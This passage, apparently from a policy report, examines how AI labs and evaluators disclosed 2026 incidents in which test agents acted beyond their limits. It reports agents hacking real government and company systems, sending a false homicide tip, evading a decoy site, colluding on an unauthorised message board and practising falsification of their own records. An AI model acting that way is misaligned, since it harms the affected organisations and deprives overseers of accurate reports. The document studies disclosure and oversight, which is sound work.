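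A search can also miss whatever it was not designed to find. In September, Anthropic reported that it had widened its review to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, which a Claude model then examined. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip more than two months after 18 July. By that account, the discovery came after this review had ended. The model that sent the tip was supposed to be using real web pages, so signs of internet access would not have distinguished its run from thousands of harmless ones.

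The Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They complained more about the tip's content than about Anthropic's delay in telling them. They said that "unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators", and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to the police. The delay would have mattered more if the spam filter had not caught the tip, because detectives could have spent weeks on it before anyone told them to stop.

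Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", meaning that a model works around an obstacle when it should stop. It said it was changing its training, and EconoTimes reports that it also restricted its test models' access to the live internet. Those changes should prevent some incidents, but they do little to reveal the ones that still happen.

Even if OpenAI had emailed Services Australia three days after 12 August, the agency would have heard about the break-in 57 days after it happened. Monitoring that caught the agent in June would have saved far more time than a faster email. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had since added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet in a way it is not supposed to (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for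 independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026).

### When the company was still investigating

OpenAI attributes the rest of the Medicare delay to its investigation. It says it found the activity in mid-August and wanted to complete its inquiry before giving the affected agencies a detailed account. It concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The explanation does not justify the wait, although it is believable given that OpenAI was searching an enormous number of records and had found several Australian sites. Services Australia needed to know which page had the vulnerability and roughly what the agent had done there, and OpenAI's eventual email was only five paragraphs long. OpenAI may not have known everything in the email on 12 August, but it is hard to see why an account of that length needed four more weeks. Anthropic sent notices to the three affected organisations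 three days after identifying the incidents, while it was still investigating. It had a simpler job, with fewer organisations to contact, but had still reached only two of them by the time it published.

OpenAI also missed a better chance to report the break-in. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then the acting prime minister, in September. Bot Mutiny reports that Marles later said Altman had not mentioned the break-in, which OpenAI's security team had documented weeks before the meeting. Altman may not have known about it, in which case staff had failed to pass the news up to him. If he did know, OpenAI chose to rely on an email that went to a public inbox.

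Prime Minister Albanese complained that the government had heard about the event almost three months after it happened (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's engagement constructive after the first notice but called "the initial timeliness and method of disclosure" inadequate.

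OpenAI published an apology on 28 September, four days after the prime minister's announcement. Kwon repeated it before the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and admitted that the company had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). He also said OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting scheme in Australia. This commitment is useful to have on record, though OpenAI would have found it hard to oppose such a scheme.

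The Australian government also lost time. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email. PM&C found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks. Officials were unsure whether this incident was something new, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. The government was also slow to publish. On 10 November it released the review's 18 recommendations without the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

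A company that publishes before its investigation has finished may misinterpret what happened, as Anthropic's reports illustrate. In July the company described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that it mainly blamed the test equipment and the people running it, not the models' dispositions. In September it judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Readers of the first report therefore got an interpretation that was too favourable to the models. But the facts that the victims needed in July did not depend on this question, and Anthropic could correct the interpretation later. It had also said in July that it would update its account and was arranging a review by METR, an independent evaluator.

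### When the company knew and did not tell

Google is the clearest case of a lab that knew about an incident and did not tell the public. It learned at the end of July that Gemini had hacked three other companies in May. The public found out in September from the Wall Street Journal, whose report Google then confirmed. According to the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google felt the hacks did not require public disclosure.

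The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), that Google kept the hacks quiet "for months", overstates how long Google knew about them. More than half of the time between May and September had passed before Irregular told Google. Still, Google stayed silent for about seven weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic had published accounts of similar incidents, which makes an unfinished investigation a weaker excuse.

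The harm done by Google's silence depends partly on when the three companies were told, which Google has not disclosed. If Irregular or Google told them in July, they could repair their systems, and the delay in telling the public made little difference to them. If nobody told them until September, they remained exposed for seven weeks to anyone who found the same weaknesses. Other labs probably lost little, because Anthropic had described the faulty test arrangement on 30 July and urged them to search their own records. But the public did not learn that all four of the clients Irregular had warned were affected, rather than three. People needed that fact to judge whether labs supervise their evaluators properly, because it makes the incidents harder to attribute to bad luck in choosing an evaluator.

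Irregular was in a similar position on 7 August, when it would not tell a reporter whether more clients were affected. An evaluator has some reason to leave such an announcement to its client, but in this case two companies knew about the Gemini hacks and neither told the public.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described what its models had done but did not name the organisations involved, some of which were US government agencies. Anthropic says it withheld the names at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It seems reasonable to tell those who must fix a problem more than those who only need to know that it exists. But The New York Times soon named the State Department and the Philadelphia police, in a report that Political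 Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then told AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents immediately and called this "not optional", according to Cross, though that does not establish whether any law required it.

### How one disclosure led to others

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted at least one competitor to search its records. Anthropic says it began its review in response, and it found its three incidents within three days of the announcement. It also commended OpenAI for publishing. The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to examine its own earlier runs, and it found the Medicare break-in that way.

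OpenAI's disclosure probably affected labs other than Anthropic too. According to Constantin, Irregular told four labs in late July that their models had breached outside systems. Anthropic, however, says that it notified Irregular on 27 July, and that neither company had known about the open internet connection until Anthropic's review. Irregular's warnings to Google and Meta therefore seem to have resulted from Anthropic's search, which OpenAI's disclosure had prompted. If so, a single announcement brought incidents at several other labs to light within about ten days, and some of those incidents were three months old.

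This is an example of W, the benefit of a report to everyone else. The companies whose systems Claude had entered, two of which had noticed nothing, gained a good deal from Anthropic's discoveries, while OpenAI gained little.

Disclosure also seems to harm the second company less than the first. OpenAI had to explain an embarrassing incident with nothing to compare it to. Anthropic could compare its incidents with OpenAI's, and it listed the differences: its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, its own review had found the incidents, and its newest model had stopped by itself. In the reporting inequality, C had fallen. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) discussed the two companies' cases together and noted that in both, the models seemed to be trying to complete their assigned tests, not pursuing goals of their own. This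 is an argument for having labs report at the same time, since a lab suffers less when its incident is one of several.

Google still did not publish, even though disclosure had become easier. OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to look for incidents and gave those that found any an example to follow, but it could not make them publish. The timing also does not show that every later search was a response to OpenAI. Labs were running more capable agents through longer tests in 2026, and some would presumably have come across incidents anyway.

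Anthropic provided the one published example of a search that found nothing. It told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed its records and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). If labs routinely made such statements, outsiders would have more reason to suspect a lab that made none.

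### What the record leaves out

These delays all come from cases that somebody eventually disclosed, so they measure how long disclosure took in those cases but not how often labs report.

Incidents that outsiders noticed or revealed offer a partial check, and there are at least three.

- Hugging Face seems to have detected the intrusion itself. Anthropic lists it as a difference from OpenAI's case that its own victims had noticed nothing.
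- The Wall Street Journal revealed the Gemini hacks.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

The Gemini hacks are the most informative of the three cases because Google had decided not to publish them and might never have changed its mind. The British case happened on equipment that wasn't Anthropic's, so a search of Anthropic's own test records might have missed it.

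With many more cases, researchers could estimate the number of hidden incidents with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose labs disclosed 30 incidents in a year and outsiders independently discovered 10, 6 of which the labs had also disclosed. If the labs disclosed the same 60% of all incidents, there would have been about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50, including 20 that the labs did not disclose.

Three cases are far too few for this estimate, and the method also assumes that the two groups make their discoveries independently. Outsiders are likely to notice the incidents that leave obvious traces, which are also the hardest for a lab to keep quiet, so the estimate would be too low. The victims' record of detecting incidents in 2026 suggests that this bias is large. Services Australia, the Philadelphia police and the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had all either noticed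 nothing or failed to understand what they had. Even if somebody notices a trace, it may not lead back to a lab. The site that hosted Claude's malicious software removed it automatically within about an hour, but only Anthropic's review in July connected it to an AI test.

The known delays are also likely to be shorter than the true ones, because the incidents that take longest to find have not been found yet. If a lab typically takes three months to find an incident, very few of the incidents from October and November 2026 would be public by early December. An apparent improvement late in the year could mean only that labs have not yet found the recent incidents.

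Counting incidents by company would be misleading too. Anthropic accounts for half of the rows in the first table. Its models may have misbehaved more often, but it also described its searches in more detail than the other labs and published minor cases that a competitor might have left out. All four companies in the table are American, which is not evidence that agents from labs in other countries behaved better. A ranking based on these counts would penalise the companies that searched hardest for incidents, much as travel bans penalised South Africa.

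Rates are fairer than counts, but calculating them requires labs to publish how much they searched as well as what they found. Anthropic reported six runs in 141,006 from one search and four incidents in 481 million records from another. These rates differ enormously, mainly because the larger search included many records from work unrelated to hacking. Another lab could compare itself with either figure only if it had searched the same kind of tests for the same kind of behaviour. The Australian parliamentary inquiry proposed the more direct solution of placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Those experts could see cases that a company had found and decided not to publish, but they would still depend on someone having searched.

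## Evaluators and findings of dangerous capability

The Australian parliamentary inquiry wanted independent experts inside AI companies. Evaluators already do part of that job, on terms they agree with each lab. They matter most for dangerous-capability findings, because a lab faces almost no chance of exposure if no one else has run the test. In the earlier example, the lab reported once q, the chance of exposure, was above 0.45. Suppose an evaluator has an 80 percent chance of finding the same capability and, if it does, a 60 percent chance of publishing the finding. Then q is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the lab does better to report. If the lab's contract with the evaluator halves the chance of publication, q falls to 0.24 and the lab does better to stay silent.

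### From contract to publication

An outside test usually starts with an agreement on which model the evaluator will test, for how long, and what it may say afterwards. The lab then provides access, often with some safety filters switched off so the evaluator can find out the most the model can do. The evaluator sends its results to the lab, which checks them for errors and confidential information before the evaluator publishes anything. Sometimes only the lab publishes, and it chooses which results to include.

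A warning can get lost at any of these steps. A confidentiality clause may stop the evaluator from telling another lab that its model probably has the same fault. The lab's review may not finish until the model is on sale. Evaluators also have little time. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running at least thousands of simulations before a release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. The incidents it reports happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and Irregular's staff had to distinguish them from the hacking the models were supposed to do.

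An evaluator that depends on labs for income has a further reason to be discreet. Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that this matters a good deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the way auditors were paid. AI evaluators paid from a common fund would still depend on labs for access, since nobody can test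 an unreleased model without the lab's help.

When something goes wrong during a test, it may be unclear who has to report it. Irregular built a test around a fictional company whose name matched a real web domain, and several labs' models attacked the real site. Irregular says it waited to publish its report until its customers had commented publicly, "out of respect for their respective processes". Irregular was the only company that knew about every case, so the public had to wait for the slowest customer to comment before hearing from it.

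Irregular now wants evaluators and labs to agree in advance on how to share transcripts, which are records of what a model did and wrote during a test. The same agreement could name who notifies the owner of an affected system and set a date after which either party may publish alone.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to independently assess one part of the Hugging Face break-in. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The public rarely learns the terms of such work, but the investigators had secured the right to give a general description of theirs. The table draws on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

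| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July 2026, chosen by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, agreed on 29 July; OpenAI had asked for one of them |
| Records provided | About 1,300 transcripts, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other |
| Access refused or unavailable | The main model involved, and direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
| Payment | None, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
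| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms |

These terms did not prevent an embarrassing report. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They also found that about 700 had joined the attack, and that agents had practised falsifying the records of their own actions.

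The agreed scope probably kept more from the public than OpenAI's deletions did. It excluded whether the company's safeguards worked, how far the break-in had gone, whether OpenAI had investigated it properly, and whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else. The Medicare break-in happened a week before the period under investigation began, and OpenAI had documented it by METR's last visit, on 15 and 16 August. The investigators had no mandate to examine it, whether or not anyone told them about it, and their report, published on 26 August, did not cover it.

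OpenAI also chose which records the investigators saw, at least at first. For their first two visits, it gave them about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out in its drafts that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board, and the investigators substantially revised their report. An investigator who tells a lab privately what is missing can therefore get more access, provided the lab wants the report to be credible.

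OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the reading because the transcripts were far too long for three people. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR caught the model making errors and judging the agents charitably in its review, and could not rule out that it had lied.

OpenAI's deletions were easier to judge. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement at the top of the public version, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Readers therefore know that someone outside the company has seen the missing material and does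 not think it would change the findings.

METR, which conducted the investigation, writes that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it knew its report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It admits that this influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The concern is partly about the public interest, because if a lab suffers for letting investigators in while a competitor avoids trouble by keeping them out, the next lab has good reason to refuse. A rule that every lab must admit outside investigators after a serious incident would remove the advantage of refusing.

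Preparing for an outside review can reveal an incident before the reviewer has read anything. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was collecting records for METR in August when it came across a set of transcripts that its first search had missed, in which its models had internet access. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

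### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a small evaluation company, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers, which did not exist, on the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and runs its own tests of AI models. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) reports that the agents searched for hidden pages, tried to inject commands into the site's database, and impersonated Epoch's staff by name and job title. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address, and returned to it twice. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) lists three events and states that the agents reached no private data.

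Both organisations published reports on the same day in November, although no regulator had required it. Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in supervision when a manager went on medical leave. Neely thinks each was open mainly because it was certain the other would publish. This fits the reporting inequality. With q close to 1, the lab in the earlier example would lose nearly 20 by staying silent and 9 by reporting.

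But both organisations had unusually little to lose by reporting. Nobody had been harmed, and they could gain a reputation for candour, as Neely acknowledges. The two reports are therefore weak evidence of what a large lab would do after a damaging incident. A dangerous-capability finding also has no victim who might publish it first. A government could create some of the same pressure by having two evaluators test a model separately, each free to publish, so that neither the lab nor either evaluator could count on the others to stay silent.

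Epoch proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it, and full reporting afterwards. Consent presumably has to come from the owners of any outside systems that the agents are likely to use. Requiring consent would not have helped in Irregular's tests, because nobody intended the models to attack a real company. Monitoring could have caught those attacks as they happened, and a full reporting requirement would have prohibited Google's seven weeks of silence. The reporting standard needs an exception for details that would help an attacker.

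### Government testers

A government institute does not need labs as paying customers, so it should find it easier to publish bad news. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promptly published bad news about itself, reporting that agents in its own cyber tests between 25 and 28 July 2026 had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval.

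AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the discovery to the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the tests within an hour. The institute published its account on 4 August, after notifying GitHub, the site that hosted the project. Detection therefore took about three days at most, and publication took another week. AISI had only 122 test runs to review, while Anthropic had 141,006, so the comparison makes AISI look better than it should. The institute also admits that general security monitoring caught the agent, because it had no system designed to watch the tests as they ran.

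AISI suspended its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it explained the changes it had made and said it could resume most of its testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Three weeks later, it published a further analysis of why the model had behaved as it did (AISI, 2026). Dangerous capabilities may go unnoticed while tests are suspended. If every tester that reported an incident had to stop work for two months, testers would also have a strong reason to report fewer incidents.

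AISI is less open about what labs' models can do. When it began testing in 2024, it said it would keep its methods confidential and publish only selected results, leaving out proprietary or security-related information. It has good reason to keep its methods secret, because a lab that knew the questions could train its model to pass. But when the institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it found no danger, reported a danger only to the lab, or did not test the model. Publishing a list of the models it had tested, with dates, would make its silence easier to interpret without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

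The American centre, CAISI, has also published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in September 2025. In late 2024, its predecessor and the British institute released results from joint tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. An American agency has little to lose by exposing faults in a Chinese model, so the DeepSeek report is poor evidence of how the centre would treat a serious finding about an American lab.

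The White House has since become more involved in CAISSI's work. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of advanced models but did not release it to the public (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. The arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, 2026, *AP sources*).

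An advantage of a direct line to the White House is that the president's staff can give orders to many agencies at once, which might have helped before the 2009 airliner plot. But an administration that promotes American AI has reason to play down a finding that would embarrass an American lab. Informal reporting makes this harder to detect, because it may leave no record of who received a warning and when. The centre could reduce this risk by logging every serious finding, with the date and the recipients, and giving the log to an auditor outside the executive branch.

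### Researchers without a contract

Some people who find problems in AI systems have no agreement with a lab. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used the public records of a service that scans web addresses for threats. They found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents, as well as three attempts to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government site. They linked at least some of this activity to agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI, and found signs that it began by 6 March, at least two months before the previously known incidents.

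They published on 23 September, the day before the Australian prime minister announced the Medicare break-in. No lab had set their dates or questions, and none could delete anything from their report. But they could see only what the agents had left in public. They could not read the agents' reasoning or be sure who had been running all of them. METR had the records but did not have the same freedom from lab control. Both kinds of investigation are useful because a lab that controls one has no control over the other.

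Ordinary users and researchers more often find flaws, such as a way to make a model ignore its safety rules. In 2025, researchers and lawyers from 24 organisations concluded that many people who find such flaws don't report them, can't find out where to report them, or post them on social media instead. They proposed a standard form for flaw reports and good-faith rules for researchers, who would avoid harming real users, protect privacy and give the company a chance to fix a flaw before they publish it. In return, labs would run disclosure programmes and offer a safe harbour to researchers who followed the rules. A central body would send each report to everyone affected.

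A flaw in one model often exists in others, so reports need to reach more than one developer. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen companies might need a day or more to fill in all their forms. The paper's system, FLARE-AI, replaces these with a single form. The form has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and shows only those that fit the case. FLARE-AI uses the answers to suggest which developers, security agencies and incident databases should receive the report, and the researcher chooses among them. Researchers do not have to decide whether they have found a "vulnerability" or an "incident", a distinction that experts also dispute.

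FLARE-AI launched in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. More may join, since Zhu and colleagues consulted Anthropic, Google and several security bodies while designing it. The system makes reporting easier, but it does not make the news more welcome to the labs that receive it, and they still have no obligation to act on the reports.

Sending a report to more recipients also increases the risk of a leak. If each of 12 organisations has a 2 percent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 22 percent. *Position*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, argues that ordinary AI incident reports lack the information needed to weigh the benefit of sharing a weakness immediately against the risk of alerting attackers. It adds that because labs keep their models confidential, recipients often cannot check a flaw by reproducing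 it, as they could with ordinary software. The paper proposes an independent third party to oversee the reporting of AI security incidents. This body could decide which recipients need the full report and which need only a summary.

### Dividing a finding into levels

Some of the information in a dangerous-capability finding is much more hazardous than the rest. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed reporting tiers for tests of whether models could help people misuse biology, so that more sensitive details go to narrower audiences. The table applies that idea to an invented test in which people without scientific training try to plan a dangerous experiment.

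| Level | Example | Audience | Main risk if it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | The model gives untrained people useful help | The public | Some people may be encouraged to try |
| How strong it is | They complete 60 percent of the steps with the model and 20 percent without it | Governments and other labs' safety teams | Attackers learn which model and which tasks to concentrate on |
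| How the testers elicited it | The exact requests, tools and sequence of steps | The lab that built the model, and a government tester that can repeat the test | Attackers can copy the method |

With this division, a lab can no longer cite the danger of the method as a reason for saying nothing. But the levels overlap somewhat, because telling people that something is possible may help a competent attacker, who then knows that a search will succeed. A figure such as 60 percent also means little to outsiders who don't know how hard the tasks were, so they have to trust whoever ran the test. A second evaluator could make the claim more credible without spreading the method by repeating the test confidentially and publishing only whether it got a similar result.

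Other labs fall between the levels because they need enough detail to find the same capability in their own models, but they are also competitors who may want it for their products. The method itself is often the quickest way for them to find the capability, but it may be better to give them a ready-made test that returns a score than to explain how the testers got their result.

### How long to keep a method secret

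How long a lab should delay publication depends on how quickly defenders can act and how soon attackers would find the method themselves. Suppose attackers who have the method cause 10 units of harm a week until defenders repair the weakness. If the lab publishes everything at once, attackers have the method immediately, and defenders hurry to repair the weakness in four weeks. If the lab warns only the defenders, the repair takes eight weeks, but attackers have to discover the method on their own. If the lab tells nobody, the weakness is never repaired. The table gives the average harm in each case for two rates of discovery. For the case where the lab tells nobody, it counts only the first year.

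| What the lab does | Attackers have a 5% chance of finding it each week | Attackers have a 30% chance each week |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything at once | 40 | 40 |
| Warns only the defenders | 16 | 58 |
| Tells nobody | 343 | 497 |

Warning only the defenders is best when attackers are unlikely to find the method soon. Once the attackers' chance of finding it exceeds about 16 percent a week, publishing immediately does less harm than warning only the defenders. Telling nobody is by far the worst choice in either case. A lab therefore has a reason to keep a dangerous method from attackers for a while, but not to keep the warning from people who could fix the weakness.

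The example assumes that a repair is possible. If a model helps users make a biological weapon, the lab can restrict that model in days, but nobody can quickly protect the public against a new pathogen. If the method of getting that help also worked on models that anyone can download, no company could withdraw them all. The case for keeping the method secret is then stronger and may last for years, but governments still need an early warning so they can prepare.

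### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords, and told the US government privately. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both labs to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

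The labs responded on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), saying that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Their disclosure roughly follows the levels in the table. The public knows that the weaknesses exist and how serious the labs say they are, while only the government and a limited number of staff know the method. This seems a sensible first step. Old encryption remains in use for years in bank systems, cars and medical devices, so publishing a practical attack would give criminals far more time to use it than WannaCry's creators had.

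Slow repairs also limit how long secrecy can help. Suppose it takes three years to replace a weak encryption method, and other people have a 1 percent chance of finding the weakness each week. There is then a 79 percent chance that someone finds it before the replacement is complete. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the code. Each month that users keep relying on the old method can therefore do considerable harm, even if there is no immediate threat.

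The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes a related objection in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. A pause would not stop researchers in other countries, and it would delay work on better encryption. The NSA could reply that two labs with unusually capable models may be well ahead of everyone else, in which case a pause might gain useful time. Which side is right depends mostly on how far ahead the labs are, which the public cannot yet check.

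The NSA is also an awkward recipient for such a warning, because it might want to use the weakness itself, as it did with the flaw behind EternalBlue. Its reported request may have been entirely protective. But the labs would have more reason to trust the process if an agency with no use for the attack received the findings at the same time and had the authority to start replacing whatever was weak. NIST, which sets federal encryption standards, could fill that role.

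### When the hazard is a pretext

Citing information hazards to justify silence is suspicious when the withheld information would not help an attacker. Google could have announced that Gemini had entered three companies' systems and left out how it did so. In METR's case, OpenAI instead cited intellectual property as its reason for limiting quotations from its agents. Protecting intellectual property may be a legitimate commercial interest, but a lab that called it a safety precaution would be misleading people.

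It is also suspicious if a lab says a finding is too dangerous to publish but has not told the people who could reduce the danger, since a real hazard makes a private warning more urgent. Setting no date to reconsider is suspicious too, because the reason for secrecy usually weakens as defenders fix the problem and other researchers get closer to the same result.

Even these signs can mislead, because the public can't see a private warning, and an honest lab that gave one may look the same as a lab that has told nobody. Somebody independent has to see what the lab withholds. The statement at the top of METR's report shows one way to do this. The lab keeps the details secret, and an outsider who has read them says publicly whether anything important is missing. For the cryptography findings, Anthropic and OpenAI could show the details in confidence to a few cryptographers who work for neither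 the labs nor the NSA, and let them say whether the threat to the public is as remote as the companies believe.

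## Aviation: a neutral recipient and limited immunity

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no way to warn TWA's.

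Both crews misunderstood the words "cleared for the approach". A controller gave Flight 514 this clearance 44 nautical miles from the airport without stating a minimum altitude, and the captain took it as permission to descend to 1,800 feet immediately. While descending, he noticed that his chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch, but the crew decided it did not apply. Pilots had come to rely on controllers to keep them clear of high ground, while controllers considered this the pilots' job, according to the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US crashes.

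The United crew discovered their error when they reviewed the approach after landing, and they reported it through a programme their airline had started in January 1974. The programme let pilots report mistakes anonymously, and United promised not to punish them. United contacted the Dulles tower and asked several other pilots to read the chart. They all read it correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend changes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and runs air traffic control. United quickly reminded its crews to check the minimum altitudes, but the warning went only to them and not to other airlines.

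The FAA had known of the problem for years. In July 1970, TWA itself had warned the agency that the unclear wording could lead to disaster. The FAA issued a notice cautioning its controllers that December but cancelled it six months later. A way for airlines to warn each other would have helped TWA's pilots without depending on the FAA to act.

### Why pilots would not report to the FAA

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. In May 1975, the FAA offered to waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if one of them reported it within five days. The offer excluded accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. But reports under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) went to the FAA itself. The agency asked for a name and signature on the form, and promised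 anonymity only on request and "to the extent permitted by law".

The scheme received no reports in its first six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive reports. The FAA then turned to NASA, which researches aviation as well as space and has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. In its first quarter, it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

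The immunity had hardly changed. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) kept the five-day limit and still protected everyone involved in an incident. The main differences were that NASA received the reports and returned the sender's name instead of keeping it. This makes the comparison unusually good evidence for using a neutral recipient, though it is not a clean experiment, because representatives of the pilots and other groups had helped design the second scheme and promoted it to their members.

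### What happens to a report

Suppose an airline pilot misreads an instruction and descends 600 feet too low. She describes the event on a paper or online form and puts her name, address and telephone number on a separate identification strip. Anyone involved in aviation can file a report. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts 8,846 reports in February 2026, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,418 from private and other general aviation pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 266 from air traffic controllers.

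According to Hooey's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2021), two experts screen each report within three days. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the name still attached. For other reports, an analyst may phone the pilot to ask what she saw, what she expected and why she acted as she did. NASA then date-stamps the strip with her name on it and returns it to her without keeping a copy. This gives her proof that she filed and leaves NASA with no record of her name, but it also means that nobody can ask her further questions later.

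Analysts then de-identify the report by removing whatever shows who sent it or whom it concerns. They delete the names of people and companies, make the date and time less exact, and may call the airport "ZZZ". They also match the report with any others about the same event, such as one from the captain.

If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can deal with it. It issued 36 alerts in February 2026, 13 of them about airports and their procedures. Selected reports go into an online database that anyone can search. According to AOPA, about 7 percent of reports reach it. Some reports also appear in *CALLBACK*, a monthly bulletin read about 1.5 million times a year.

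The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million since it began. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025. AOPA counted 94,302 in 2017, or about 7,900 a month.

### What the immunity covers

In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, who directed the reporting system, distinguishes two protections. The first, use immunity, stops the FAA from using a report, or anything it learned from the report, to punish someone. The second waives the penalty when the FAA learns of the same violation from another source, such as radar. Reynard thought the system could conceivably have started without the waiver but not without use immunity.

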